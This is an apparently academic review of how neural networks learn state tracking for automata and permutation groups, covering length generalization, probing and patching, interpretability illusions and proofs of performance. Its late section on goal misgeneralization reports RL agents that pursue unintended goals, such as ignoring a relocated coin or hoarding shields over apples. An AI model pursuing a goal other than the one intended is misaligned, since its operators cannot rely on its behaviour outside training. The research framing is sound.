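In the bilinear network, each symbol multiplies the hidden state by a matrix. The same pattern appeared on S₅ and with two newer transformer designs. Ebrahimi and colleagues suggest that a chain of thought is a poor fit for recurrent networks because the networks must reconstruct all the running sums from a fixed-size hidden state after the input ends.

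Their data allow a rough check of these values. With a chain of thought, the transformer needed 33 sequences to learn addition modulo 5 at length 5 and 30 at length 10, but 1,100 to learn all lengths from 2 to 10 together. If each of the nine lengths takes about 32 sequences by itself, κ is 9 × 32/1,100, or 0.26. With a sum after every symbol, the LSTM needed 95 sequences at length 5 and 70 at length 10, but only 107 for all lengths together, so κ is about 6 or 7.

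#### Values below 1

Ebrahimi and colleagues interpret values below 1 as interference, with solutions for different lengths competing for space in the network. A value slightly below 1 can also arise simply because some lengths take more examples to learn than others. Suppose one length takes 100 examples and another 300, and learning one neither helps nor hinders learning the other. If the mixed training set is split evenly between the two lengths, it must contain 600 sequences to include 300 of the harder length. κ is then 400/600, or 0.67, without any interference.

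This cannot explain the value of 0.28, because lengths 5 and 10 took nearly the same number of examples. Another possible cause is the layout of the chain of thought. To compute the next running sum, the network needs the previous sum and the matching input symbol. If all inputs have ten symbols, that symbol is always the same distance back, and a transformer can rely on that distance. With mixed lengths the distance varies, so the transformer has to find the symbol in some other way.

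#### The link with longer inputs

Ebrahimi and colleagues also tested networks at twice the longest training length. Networks succeeded on these longer inputs in the cases with a high κ and failed in those with κ near or below 1. On addition modulo 5, the LSTMs trained with a sum after every symbol were perfectly accurate at the doubled length. LSTMs trained with a chain of thought scored close to guessing, as did the transformers in every format. Both groups of LSTMs have the same architecture, so κ did not just reflect the type of network.

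The correlation is based on a handful of combinations of network and format, and κ describes a training method rather than a finished network. Calculating κ for lengths up to 10 takes nine searches for the separate lengths and one for the joint task, which can require up to 3,000 training runs in total. κ may justify more or less confidence in the every-length claim for networks trained that way, but it can't distinguish between two runs that score equally well but behave differently on long inputs.

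A shortcut can also have a high κ. A network that counts the 1s and looks up the remainder in a table can learn the remainders of small counts from short sequences and reuse them on longer ones. Training on several lengths together would then reduce the data needed, but the network would still fail once the count exceeded those in its table.

Even without κ, the joint data requirement shows how the difficulty changes with length. The table gives the number of sequences needed to learn parity at all lengths from 2 up to a maximum, when the correct state is given after every symbol.

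| Longest sequence | 5 | 10 | 20 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 27 | 313 | 2,000 | 11,700 |
| LSTM | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 |

A longer sequence contains more correct states to learn from, so a network that reuses the same update at each step should need fewer training sequences as the length grows. The number needed does fall for the LSTM, but it grows more than 400-fold for the transformer.

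### Histories that lead to the same state

Tests can also target the states directly. If two histories lead to the same state, any continuation added to both must give the same correct outputs, but if they lead to states that differ in their effects, some continuation must give different ones. In 2024 Vafa and colleagues proposed checking whether a model follows these rules. Zhang and Li cite their work for the point that a model can predict well without recovering the underlying states.

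The difference matters most when the required output carries little information about the state. Suppose a walker starts in the middle of a corridor of 101 cells, and after each step the network must report whether the walker can move left, right or both. Both moves are possible everywhere except in the two end cells. The walker reaches an end in only about one in 1.3 million random walks of 100 steps, and in all the others a network that always answers "both" is right at every step without tracking anything.

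Two histories are enough to reveal this network's error. After 49 steps to the left, the walker is in the second cell. After 49 steps that alternate between left and right, starting with left, it is next to the middle. After one more step to the left, the first walker is at the end and can only go right, while the second can still go either way, but the network's output is the same for both.

Comparing two histories that lead to the same state can be just as effective. In the parity example where the network's table of remainders stops at 75, a history of seventy-six 0s and one of seventy-six 1s both lead to state 0. After one more 1, the correct state is 1 in both cases, but the network outputs 1 for the first history and 0 for the second. The test sequences have 77 symbols, well within the training length of 100. Random testing would be very unlikely to find this error, but a tester would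 have no reason to compare these two histories without suspecting that the network counts.

Zhang and Li ran this kind of test on one LSTM and one GRU in the two-object stage on A₅. They built histories that ended in each of the 60 states and continued them with the same symbols. When a pair of histories had the same two objects in the same places, the networks' later answers agreed at least 99.5 percent of the time, even if the exact states differed. When the placement of those objects differed, the answers agreed at most 1.2 percent of the time. The test identified the three states that the networks treated as one, although it did not specify them in advance.

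These tests can strengthen the training-length claim by covering inputs that random samples miss. They cannot establish the every-length claim or the procedure claim when the history and its continuation together stay within the training length. For example, the parity network with a table up to 100 would pass all of them at length 100.

#### Strings close to the boundary

Random strings are a poor test when a network must decide whether a string belongs to a language. The language (ab+bbaa)* contains 121,393 of the roughly 10¹⁵ strings of 50 symbols, so a network that rejects everything is wrong on only one random string in nine billion.

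A test set with equal numbers of valid and invalid strings is better, but a network can still score well on it by using a shortcut if the invalid strings are random. Every valid string has as many a's as b's, while only 11 percent of random 50-symbol strings do. A network that only compares the two counts would accept all the valid strings and reject 89 percent of the invalid ones, scoring 94 percent overall.

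Near-boundary strings are invalid strings that differ slightly from valid ones. Swapping the last two symbols of "abab" gives "abba", which is not in the language but has equal numbers of a's and b's. The network that compares counts would accept every invalid string made by such a swap, so its accuracy on them would be zero. But replacing one a with a b makes the counts unequal, and the same network would correctly reject every string made this way. A large gap between accuracy on random strings and on near-boundary strings therefore reveals a shortcut, but a small gap doesn't rule one out, because the tester may have chosen a change that the shortcut can detect.

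Near-boundary strings add nothing to a test of parity, because changing any symbol changes the answer, so every string is near the boundary. A parity network with a limited table makes its errors on strings with unusual counts. For any language, a network that is exact up to the training length also classifies near-boundary strings of that length correctly.

### Symbol pairs missing from training

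Researchers can also test for memorized patterns by removing some of them from the training data. Lee (2026), in *A Held-Out Transition-Pair Falsifier for Long-Horizon Non-Abelian State Tracking*, excluded certain pairs of adjacent symbols from all training sequences and included them in every test sequence. A network that relies on memorized results for pairs has none for the excluded pairs, while a network that has learned what each symbol does on its own can still apply the two symbols in turn.

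The task, S₃ × S₃, is to track the arrangement of two separate sets of three objects, which gives 36 states. Two of the four symbols rearrange the first set, and the other two rearrange the second. Lee chose one symbol from each pair and never let those two appear next to each other, in either order. The model was a recurrent network that converts its final hidden state to the nearest of the 36 states. Lee trained it on sequences of eight symbols and tested it on sequences of 4,096 to 1,048,576 symbols.

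The network gave the right final state on all 250 test sequences at every length. Three comparison models with a similar conversion at the end, including a GRU, were right on at most 15 of 250 at the two longest lengths, where guessing would give about seven. The order of two symbols doesn't matter when they act on different sets, so Lee repeated the experiment with barred pairs from the same set, for which it does. The recurrent network was again right every time, and the comparison models stayed close to chance.

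The recurrent network's success shows that it did not depend on having seen those pairs. The comparison models' failures are much harder to interpret. On a separate six-state task in which order matters, they scored 16 to 19 percent, and guessing gives 16.7 percent, so they may have failed on S₃ × S₃ for reasons unrelated to the barred pairs. Each model was trained on only 200 sequences, in 25 updates, whereas the GRUs that Zhang and Li trained on S₅ had thousands. Lee's network also received extra training signals about each symbol's effect and the group's rules, which the comparison models with the similar conversion did not receive.

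The evidence is limited in other ways too. Lee did not test a transformer and has not published the core of the successful model, so other researchers cannot examine its update or retrain it. A preliminary experiment on S₅ gave similar results, but Lee notes that the undisclosed design may be especially well suited to that group.

All the reported test sequences were far longer than the training sequences, so the experiment changed the length and the symbol pairs at once. A version at the training length would be easy to run. Of the 65,536 possible sequences of eight symbols, 36,894 contain at least one of the pairs barred in the main experiment. Testing a network on some of these would show whether it depends on familiar pairs even at the training length.

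Even then, barring a pair of adjacent symbols from training can also change how often each symbol appears. If a tester bars "11" from parity training sequences of 100 symbols, no sequence can contain more than fifty 1s, and a typical one contains about 28. A random test sequence contains about 50. A network that counts 1s could therefore fail because of the unfamiliar count rather than the unfamiliar pair. To separate the two causes, the tester would need sequences with one or two barred pairs but a familiar number of 1s.

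With that correction, a network that counts and looks up the remainder would pass, because the count does not depend on which symbols are neighbours. Passing rules out one alternative to the procedure claim, a memorized table of neighbouring pairs, but not other shortcuts. A test at eight symbols would also provide no evidence about the every-length claim.

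## Evidence from inside the network

Two networks can be perfectly accurate at the lengths they were trained on and still compute their answers in different ways. No test of their outputs at those lengths can distinguish them, but examining their internals may. Each layer of a transformer produces a list of numbers, called activations, at every position in the input sequence. Researchers study these activations mainly by probing and patching.

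### Probing and patching

A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, that predicts some quantity, such as the parity of the permutation so far, from the activations at one layer. The researcher leaves the network unchanged, trains the probe on activations from one set of sequences, and tests it on others. High accuracy shows that the activations contain the quantity, but not that later layers use it.

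Low probe accuracy is ambiguous too. Li and colleagues trained some networks that correctly output the arrangement of three objects. The arrangement determines its parity, yet a linear probe cannot read the parity from any layer. These networks represent the six arrangements differently, but no flat boundary separates the three even ones from the three odd ones.

Patching tests whether the network uses what its activations contain. The researcher runs the network on a "clean" input and on a "corrupted" one that leads to a different answer, then repeats the corrupted run with some activations copied from the clean run. (Zhang and Li's swaps of hidden states in recurrent networks were a form of patching.) Let D be the log-probability of the clean answer minus that of the corrupted answer. The effect of the patch is

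(D_patched − D_corrupted) / (D_clean − D_corrupted).

If D is 8 in the clean run, −8 in the corrupted run and 4 after patching, the effect is 12/16, or 0.75. A value of 1 means the copied activations restore the clean answer completely, and 0 means they make no difference.

### Four procedures for tracking permutations

Li and colleagues worked out what these two methods would show for each of four procedures for composing permutations. In the sequential procedure, each layer applies one more symbol to the running state, as the intended algorithm would. The parallel procedure finds all states in a fixed number of layers, as the decomposition into counters does for S₃. No such procedure is known for S₅. The associative procedure is pairwise composition. The parity-associative procedure finds the parity in a few early layers by counting odd permutations, and uses pairwise composition to find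 the rest of the state. For three objects, the parity narrows the state to three possible arrangements, and the remaining information determines which of them is correct.

Patching can distinguish the associative procedure from the sequential one. Suppose the clean and corrupted inputs have eight symbols and differ only in the first, and the researcher restores the clean activations at one layer for all positions from the start up to some point. In the associative procedure, position 2 holds the combined effect of symbols 1 and 2 after the first layer, and the final answer depends on symbol 1 only through that position. Restoring the first two positions is therefore enough to recover the clean answer. The researcher must restore four positions after the second layer and all eight after the third. In the sequential procedure, the number of positions needed grows by only one per layer.

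| Procedure | States a probe can read after layer l | Parity a probe can read | Positions to restore after layer l |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential | the first l + 1 | the first l + 1, or none | l + 1 |
| Parallel | all, after a fixed number of layers | all, after a fixed number of layers | all, once the states are complete |
| Associative | the first 2ˡ | the first 2ˡ, or none | 2ˡ |
| Parity-associative | the first 2ˡ | all, after a few early layers | 2ˡ if both answers have the same parity; otherwise all, once the parity is complete |

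If the clean and corrupted answers differ in parity, restoring part of the sequence in the middle layers of a parity-associative network leaves the parity wrong but moves the rest of the information towards the clean answer.

### What trained language models showed

Li and colleagues generated a million sequences of 100 permutations for each of S₃ and S₅, and kept a tenth of them for analysis. They mainly used Pythia-160M, a small language model already trained on ordinary text, and trained it further to give the state after every symbol. They also used GPT-2 models and other sizes of Pythia, some with random starting weights.

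The trained networks fell into two groups. One matched the associative pattern in both probing and patching, and the other matched the parity-associative pattern. Networks that differed only in the order of their training data could end up in different groups. None showed the sequential or the parallel pattern.

Pythia-160M has only 12 layers to process 100 symbols, so the absence of the sequential pattern is expected. The internal evidence also indicates which shortcut the network is likely to use.

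Attention weights supported the grouping. In the early layers of parity-associative networks, some attention heads (units that each compute their own attention weights) attended almost exclusively to odd permutations, as counting them requires. The researchers calculated the share of sequence lengths at which a head gave significantly more attention to odd permutations than to even ones. The highest average share was 90 percent for S₃ and 84 percent for S₅. In the associative networks, no head exceeded 6 percent. Attention in those networks instead formed a branching pattern that reached further back at each layer, though with many redundant links.

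The parity-associative networks trained on S₃ also arranged their codes for the six states like the corners of a triangular prism. One direction encoded parity, and position within the triangle distinguished the three states of that parity. The prism's edges paired each odd state with an even state, and these pairings varied from network to network.

Li and colleagues stress that these patterns are necessary but not sufficient for concluding that a network has learned a procedure. A network that composes most blocks in pairs but memorizes some rare combinations could produce nearly the same patterns.

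#### Steering a network towards one procedure

Model size had little effect on which procedure a network learned. GPT-2 models split about evenly between the two, whether or not they had been pretrained on ordinary text. Pythia models tended to learn the associative procedure if pretrained and the parity-associative one if not.

Training on another task first had a stronger influence. Li and colleagues first trained randomly initialised networks to predict the next symbol in artificial documents in which some permutations tended to occur together, and all of these networks later learned the associative algorithm. Training first on parity alone led networks to learn the parity-associative algorithm, including Pythia models that would otherwise have learned the associative one. Control documents made of random permutations had no effect. Gradually increasing the sequence length from 10 to 100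 had no clear effect either, as two of five GPT-2 runs learned the associative algorithm and three learned the parity-associative one.

Associative networks improved on parity and exact state together, while the other group first learned the parity over all 100 positions and then the exact state. This difference appears early, so the researchers classified the networks in the steering experiments by their accuracy at different lengths after 10,000 training steps, instead of repeating the full internal analysis.

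#### Accuracy on longer sequences

Both kinds of network were almost perfect up to about the training length, and then accuracy fell steeply. In the parity-associative networks, parity stayed correct on longer sequences than the exact state did, while in the associative networks both failed at the same length. The associative networks tended to remain accurate on longer sequences than the parity-associative ones.

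The internal pattern therefore gives some information about longer inputs that the in-distribution score does not, but it poorly predicts the length at which a network fails. With 12 layers, exact pairwise composition would work up to 2¹² = 4,096 symbols, yet the trained networks failed on much shorter sequences. Each layer must find the right earlier position and compose the permutations correctly at new distances, and analyzing 100-symbol sequences does not test whether it can.

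### Explanations that fit only familiar inputs

Probes and patches use the activations a network produces in response to particular inputs. If those inputs all come from the training distribution, the resulting explanation can miss the same failures that the accuracy score misses. For example, suppose a researcher tests the parity network whose table of remainders stops at 75 on random sequences of 100 symbols. A probe would find the count of 1s, and patching the count would change the answer as expected. The researcher might conclude that the network counts the 1s and computes the remainder. This explanation would fit almost every sequence of that length but fail on longer ones.

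In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) measured such gaps in trained networks. They trained two-layer transformers to close brackets of 20 types, nested up to ten deep. In attention, each position has a query and a key, both lists of numbers, and the score between two positions depends on how well the query of one matches the key of the other. Researchers often simplify these lists before interpreting them. Friedman and colleagues put the simplified lists back into the network and checked whether it still behaved like the original.

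One simplification kept only the directions in which the queries and keys varied most across 1,000 training sequences. With four directions, it made nearly the same predictions as the original network on sentences whose bracket structure had appeared in training. On new structures, the original was still almost perfect, but the simplified version often gave different answers, so a researcher who relied on it would have underestimated how well the network handles them.

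Another simplification gave all the attention to the highest-scoring position. It matched the original network on new structures too, but was slightly more accurate on sentences with deeper nesting than in training. A simplified network can thus make the original seem better or worse at generalizing than it is, and matching the original on one test outside the training distribution does not guarantee matching it on another.

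The simplified queries and keys may have lost details that matter only in harder cases. For example, they captured whether a bracket's depth was odd or even, but not all the finer distinctions between depths. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) demonstrates this kind of loss in a small network that computes one easy feature and one hard one. With only the two strongest directions, the network still identified the easy feature perfectly, but it identified the hard one no better than chance with fewer than four.

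The gap also appeared when Friedman and colleagues trained four-layer networks to predict the next character of Java code and tested them on JavaScript, PHP and Go. Simplified versions agreed with the original less often in the new languages, especially when the next characters repeated a name from earlier in the code. Simplifying one attention head that helped copy such names reduced agreement to 75 percent on Java and to as little as 61 percent on another language. But there was no noticeable gap on Java with deeper nesting.

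Even on familiar inputs, an extracted part of a network can score highly without matching the network. *Certified Circuits* (2026) presents a method for finding circuits, small sets of components that can perform a task alone. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, its circuits reached an accuracy of 0.95, while the full network reached 0.78. The circuits must therefore give different answers from the network on at least 17 percent of the images.

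### Predicting behaviour on unfamiliar inputs

Evidence from inside a network on familiar inputs may still predict its behavior on unfamiliar ones, even if it doesn't fully explain that behavior. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small transformers to decide whether a string of brackets is valid. In every training example, a rule requiring equal numbers of opening and closing brackets gave the same answer as a rule requiring proper nesting. The two rules give different answers for "())(", which has two brackets of each kind but is not properly nested.

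All 270 networks reached at least 99 percent accuracy on strings like those in training. On strings where the nesting and counting rules give different answers, some networks followed the nesting rule and others followed the counting rule. A few one-layer networks instead classified these strings by their first symbol, although using that rule on strings like those in training would have lowered their accuracy.

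Li, Kaufmann and colleagues then looked for attention heads that distinguished positions where closing brackets outnumbered opening ones up to that point. A string with such a position is not properly nested. Two- and three-layer networks with a head that made this distinction on familiar strings usually followed the nesting rule on the new ones. The presence of such a head therefore predicted a difference between networks that could not be seen from their accuracy on familiar strings.

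The heads' attention patterns predicted whether a network would follow the nesting rule, but were less successful at explaining why. To test whether the heads caused the behaviour, the researchers forced every head to attend equally to all earlier positions. In networks whose heads consistently favoured the violating positions, this made the networks follow the rule less often, as expected. But the more common kind of head favoured violating positions only when the final position was also violating, and otherwise favoured the other positions. Forcing equal attention in networks with this kind of head made them follow the rule more often.

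The same intervention lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6 percent on average. Its effects on familiar and unfamiliar strings were only weakly correlated (0.24). A component that seems unimportant on familiar inputs can matter a great deal on others, perhaps because the network has a substitute that works only on familiar inputs.

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) obtained a more favourable result for causal explanations in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*. They studied the language model Llama-3-8B-Instruct on five tasks. One task is to complete a sentence such as "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to" with the name that appears only once. Earlier research had found activations that record which of the two names is correct.

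For each new prompt, Huang and colleagues copied these activations into runs on several familiar prompts that the model had answered correctly. If the model then gave the answers that the copied information implied, they predicted that its answer to the new prompt was right. They measured success by the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing gives 0.5. When they changed the language of the names, the method scored 0.997 and the model's own confidence scored 0.767. The method performed best in 8 of 10 changed settings. Its advantage was small on multiple-choice questions from many subjects, where the known mechanism is very incomplete. With distracting text added, for instance, the method scored 0.81 and the model's confidence scored 0.77.

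Huang and colleagues' method needs the network's activations on each new input, but not the correct answer. It could therefore flag suspect answers on long sequences, but it could not be used to predict beforehand the length at which a network will fail. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues predict a network's rule from familiar inputs alone, but they had to test many similar networks on the unfamiliar strings to establish that the attention pattern is informative. Neither study tested networks on sequences longer than those in training.

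### Single parts and whole networks

A trained network's weights do not depend on the input, but a single weight matrix, or the attention pattern of a single layer, may reveal little about the whole computation. *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) showed this for networks that predict closing brackets. A programmer would solve this task with a stack, a list of open brackets from which each closing bracket removes the most recent one. In a transformer, the natural counterpart is a layer whose attention picks out the last unmatched opening bracket.

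Wen and colleagues proved that many other attention patterns work equally well, including equal attention to every position. If the first layer supplies each bracket's type and depth, the second layer can add a code for them at each opening bracket and subtract the same code at the matching closing bracket. In the string "[()[]", the codes for "()" and the inner "[]" cancel, and only the code for the first "[" remains, so the next closing bracket must be "]". Equal attention divides the sum by the length of the string, but a normalisation step removes this factor. If several brackets are still open, the feed-forward network can select the deepest.

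Ordinary training also produced varied attention patterns. Two-layer networks trained on strings of fewer than 28 brackets all reached at least 97 percent accuracy on new strings of that kind, but most of their attention patterns did not look like a stack. The average difference between patterns from different starting weights was 2.20 with position codes and 2.27 without them, almost as large as the 2.85 for random patterns.

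Inspecting a single weight matrix is also an unreliable way to tell what a network computes. Setting suitable weights to zero can make a sufficiently large network with random weights closely approximate any given smaller transformer. Wen and colleagues proved that, with high probability, pruning the same large network in this way can produce two networks that compute entirely different functions but share any one chosen matrix.

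Their analysis did identify a property of the whole network that matters for longer inputs. Inserting a matched pair of brackets should not affect later predictions, so the contributions of the two brackets must cancel. Under some technical conditions, a two-layer network whose first layer supplies only each bracket's type and depth must have this balance to predict as well as possible at all lengths. Among trained networks of this design, those with a larger imbalance tended to be less accurate on strings of 400 to 500 brackets. Training with a penalty for changes in output when a balanced block was added to the start of the input reduced the imbalance and improved accuracy on long strings.

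#### Clock and pizza

Modular addition is a simpler case in which two mechanisms get the same score. On a 12-hour clock, for example, 8 + 6 is 2. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) compares two algorithms that trained networks use to compute such sums. Both represent numbers as points on a circle. The clock algorithm adds the two numbers' angles. For 8 + 6, it adds 240 and 180 degrees to get 420, which is the same angle as 60 degrees, or 2 o'clock.

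The pizza algorithm uses the midpoint between the two points. For 8 and 6, the midpoint lies in the direction of 7 o'clock. For 1 and 1, which have the same sum, it lies at 1 o'clock, on the opposite side. All pairs with the sum 2 have their midpoints on this line through the centre, like a cut through a pizza, so the line determines the answer. If the two numbers are opposite each other, however, their midpoint is the centre, which lies on every such line and so doesn't determine the answer. Networks can get around this by combining several circles on which the numbers are spaced differently, and Zhong and colleagues found that they often ran several imperfect copies of the algorithm in parallel. Changing a network's width or the strength of its attention could make it switch abruptly between the clock and pizza algorithms.

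Whether these count as different algorithms depends on how much detail the description includes. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that both are versions of an approximate Chinese remainder theorem. The exact theorem shows how to recover a number from its remainders. For example, the remainders after division by 3 and by 5 identify any whole number from 0 to 14. In the networks, groups of units respond to numbers at roughly equal intervals, and the groups' combined responses identify the sum. The procedure claim has the same ambiguity, so anyone testing it must specify which details of the intended algorithm the network has to share.

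### Proofs of performance

An explanation of a network is stronger if it leads to a proof about the network's outputs. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) develops such proofs for one-layer transformers that pick the largest of several numbers. A program takes the network's weights and the proposed explanation and calculates a guaranteed minimum accuracy. If the explanation is wrong, this minimum may be too low to be useful, but it still holds.

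Running the network on every possible input gives its exact accuracy without explaining how it works. A good explanation should shorten the calculation while keeping the guaranteed accuracy close to the true accuracy. The main obstacle Gross and colleagues report is that small errors without any pattern accumulate. Suppose a hundred parts of a network each deviate from the explanation by 0.01. If the deviations have random signs, they largely cancel, leaving a total of about 0.1, but a proof must allow for a total of 1.

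In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) applied the method to networks that compose two permutations from S₅. Other researchers had already proposed two competing explanations of these networks. Wu and colleagues combined them into a more complete explanation, in which the network represents permutations by how they rearrange a small set of vectors, such as five evenly spaced points on a sphere in four dimensions.

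Their proof first constructs an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly. Because this network is symmetric, one run is enough to find how far the right answer leads every other answer. The program then bounds how far the real network's outputs can differ from the ideal ones. If the right answer leads by 5 in the idealised network and the differences can reduce this lead by at most 3, the real network must give the right answer. The guaranteed accuracy is the share of input pairs for which this argument works.

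| Method, on 100 networks | Average guaranteed accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Checking every pair | 100% | 2.20 s |
| Proof from the combined explanation | 50.4% | 0.75 s |
| Proof from one earlier explanation | 0% | not reported |

The guarantee averaged 50.4 percent, but it was at least 95 percent for 45 of the 100 networks and zero for about half. Many of the networks with a guarantee of zero were just as accurate as the others but did not work as the explanation describes. Some, for example, lacked units that the explanation requires.

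Supporters of the earlier explanation had tested it by intervening on a network's internals, using methods such as patching. Wu and colleagues repeated these interventions on a network for which that explanation could not be true, and the results again seemed to support it. They conclude that interventions can provide strong evidence against an explanation but only weaker evidence for it.

#### Proofs for every length

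*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the guarantee as a worst-case bound on accuracy for a given distribution of inputs. In the work on S₅, the inputs are the 120 × 120 = 14,400 pairs of permutations, and in the work on finding the largest number in a list, they are lists of a fixed length. Neither proof covers sequences of arbitrary length.

But composing two permutations is one step of tracking S₅. Suppose a network composes all 14,400 pairs correctly, and after each step a program converts its output into the exact code for that permutation and feeds it back to the network with the next symbol. Each step then takes a correct state to another correct state, so the system is right at every length. It also performs one state update per symbol, as the procedure claim requires. Checking all the pairs takes about two seconds, so both claims are easy to establish in this arrangement. A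 guarantee of 95 percent accuracy would not be enough, because it allows errors on 720 pairs. With a 5 percent chance of error at each step, a sequence of 14 steps would more likely than not contain a mistake.

For a recurrent network without this conversion, one must instead show that if a hidden state is within some distance of the code for the correct state, the next update brings it within the same distance of the code for the next correct state. The dial that snaps back to up or down meets this condition, unlike the drifting dial.

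This argument doesn't apply to a transformer that processes the whole sequence in one pass, because such a transformer has no repeated update. The bracket network with equal attention works at every length, but Wen and colleagues proved only that suitable weights exist, not that training finds them. A proof for a trained transformer would have to identify a property of its weights that guarantees correct answers at every length, and account for the limited precision of its arithmetic.

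## What kind of failure this is

A transformer that computes parity correctly at length 40 but not at length 128 shows capability misgeneralization. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) uses this term for a system that behaves well on its training distribution but acts incompetently outside it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of an agent that has learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order but gets stuck near the top of the map when its view is turned upside down.

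### Overfitting, underspecification and goal misgeneralization

Overfitting shows up on new sequences of the training length. A network that memorized its training sequences and guessed on all others would score 100 percent on the training sequences and about 50 percent on new parity sequences. The transformers that fail on longer sequences have passed the test on new sequences of the training length.

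A training procedure is underspecified when it can produce networks that score equally well but behave differently on other inputs, so underspecification is a property of the procedure, not of a single network. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) contrasts this with a structural conflict, in which the best score requires the wrong behaviour. For example, one diagnostic network was trained on photographs in which doctors had drawn ink marks around suspicious skin lesions. Ignoring the ink would have lowered its score on similar photographs, so any network trained well on them should rely on the ink too.

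The ten runs on 100-digit addition fit this description well. Parity fits less well. The training data left the answers on longer inputs open, and there is no structural conflict, because a network that is right at every length also gets a perfect score at length 40. Yet the transformers that Delétang and colleagues trained on parity stayed close to guessing on longer inputs, even with the best of ten seeds.

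In goal misgeneralization, an agent keeps its skills outside the training distribution but uses them to pursue a goal other than the intended one. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on the video game CoinRun, rewarding it for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agent still avoided enemies and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. Placing the coin at random in 2 percent of the training levels greatly reduced the problem.

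Longer inputs can cause this kind of failure too. Shah and colleagues trained an agent to collect apples while avoiding monsters, which it could destroy by picking up shields. Monsters were almost always present in the 25-step training episodes, so shields were useful throughout. In 200-step episodes, the agent often destroyed all the monsters early but kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. An agent trained on 100-step episodes behaved almost exactly like one trained on 200-step episodes.

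Shah and colleagues count a failure as goal misgeneralization only if the system is still capable of the intended task in the new setting. They provisionally treat a system as capable if a little tuning would make it do the task well. They also look for another non-trivial task that the system performs almost perfectly.

The distinction affects which remedies help. Ngo and colleagues consider an agent that plans with a learned model of how the world changes and a learned model of the reward. Improving the world model usually makes the agent more competent, but if the reward model is biased, it can make the agent better at pursuing the wrong goal.

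### Three ways to lose the state

This failure is capability misgeneralization, because the network's answers no longer depend on parity once the count of 1s exceeds its table of remainders. If it always outputs state 0, one could say that it performs the task "answer 0" perfectly, but that task is trivial.

Liu and colleagues use this case to connect two meanings of "shortcut". A shortcut in their sense can be exactly right, but elsewhere in machine learning the word usually means reliance on a feature that goes with the right answer in the training data but not in general, like the ink around the lesions. They observe that "partially-learned computational shortcuts can be statistical shortcuts". The count of 1s is not part of the automaton's state, and a network that uses it depends on which counts were common in training. Using the count would do no harm if the network had learned the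 remainder for every possible count.

Accumulating errors are also a capability failure, but they produce a different pattern of wrong answers. The invented dial turns by 180.5 degrees instead of 180 for each 1. A random sequence of 700 symbols contains about 350 1s, which puts the pointer about 175 degrees from its correct position. The final answer is therefore almost always wrong, whereas a network that had lost track of parity would be right half the time. Reversing the dial's answers would make them nearly all correct at this length. Training on a wider range of counts helps the network with the table, but the dial needs an update that pulls the pointer back towards the correct position.

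#### Right about the class, wrong about the state

The transformer that Zhang and Li trained on A₄ is harder to classify. It tracked the permutation's class almost perfectly but guessed among the members of that class. Tracking the class is a non-trivial task, so one might say that the network solved a coarser problem competently.

The capability test counts against calling this goal misgeneralization. Zhang and Li trained one network on S₄ for five million updates, about 67 times their usual number for that task. It then identified the class correctly 99.67 percent of the time from symbol 17 onwards. When it had the class right, it chose the exact state 8.28 percent of the time, close to the 8.33 percent expected from guessing among 12 members. In the A₄ network, linear probes of the hidden states could identify the class but did little better than chance on the member. A linear probe can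 miss information that is there, but these results give no sign of a hidden skill that a little tuning would bring out.

Zhang and Li's analysis of the training signal may explain why the exact state is so hard to learn. Suppose a network gives each of four members a probability of 1/4. Each training example raises the correct member's score in proportion to 3/4 and lowers each of the other scores in proportion to 1/4. Over four examples, each with a different correct member, the net change to each score is proportional to 3/4 − 3 × 1/4 = 0. If the network can't distinguish the four examples, it learns nothing about which member is correct.

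Zhang and Li measured the combined push from many examples at position 40 in nine trained transformers. It was only 0.8 to 3.3 percent as large as it would have been if all the pushes had pointed the same way. They have not established that this cancellation is why the networks don't learn the exact state.

The A₄ network also fails at the training length, so strictly speaking it has not misgeneralized. The networks in which Li, Guo and Andreas found a separate computation of parity are a better example. As sequences got longer, these networks began to get the exact state wrong while still getting parity right. "A coarser question" describes their answers at those lengths well enough, but we don't need to suppose that their aim changed, because one of two computations broke down sooner than the other.

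### What makes automata a clean case

Outside such experiments, it is often hard to tell what kind of failure has occurred. Langosco and colleagues note that skill and goal are hard to separate in supervised learning, where a network learns from examples labelled with the right answer. Their example is the debate over whether images altered to fool a classifier exploit a defect in the classifier or a real feature of the data.

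Automata remove several of these difficulties. The target is unambiguous, because the four entries in parity's transition table determine the correct state for a sequence of any length. Researchers can generate as many new sequences as they like, which makes overfitting easy to avoid and to detect. A program computes the labels, so a network can't be copying human annotators' mistakes. And since the correct rule gets a perfect score in training, a network loses no accuracy by learning it.

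For parity, the LSTM trained on the same distribution succeeded on longer sequences, which rules out the remaining possibility, that the training data were too poor for any learner.

### Plus, quus and grue

A philosopher might reply that none of this is surprising, because a finite set of examples never determines a function. In a 1982 book on Wittgenstein, Saul Kripke imagines someone who has never added numbers as large as 57. When asked for 68 + 57, this person answers 125. A sceptic objects that the person has always meant "quus" by "plus", where quus gives the ordinary sum if both numbers are below 57 and 5 otherwise. The person's past answers fit both functions.

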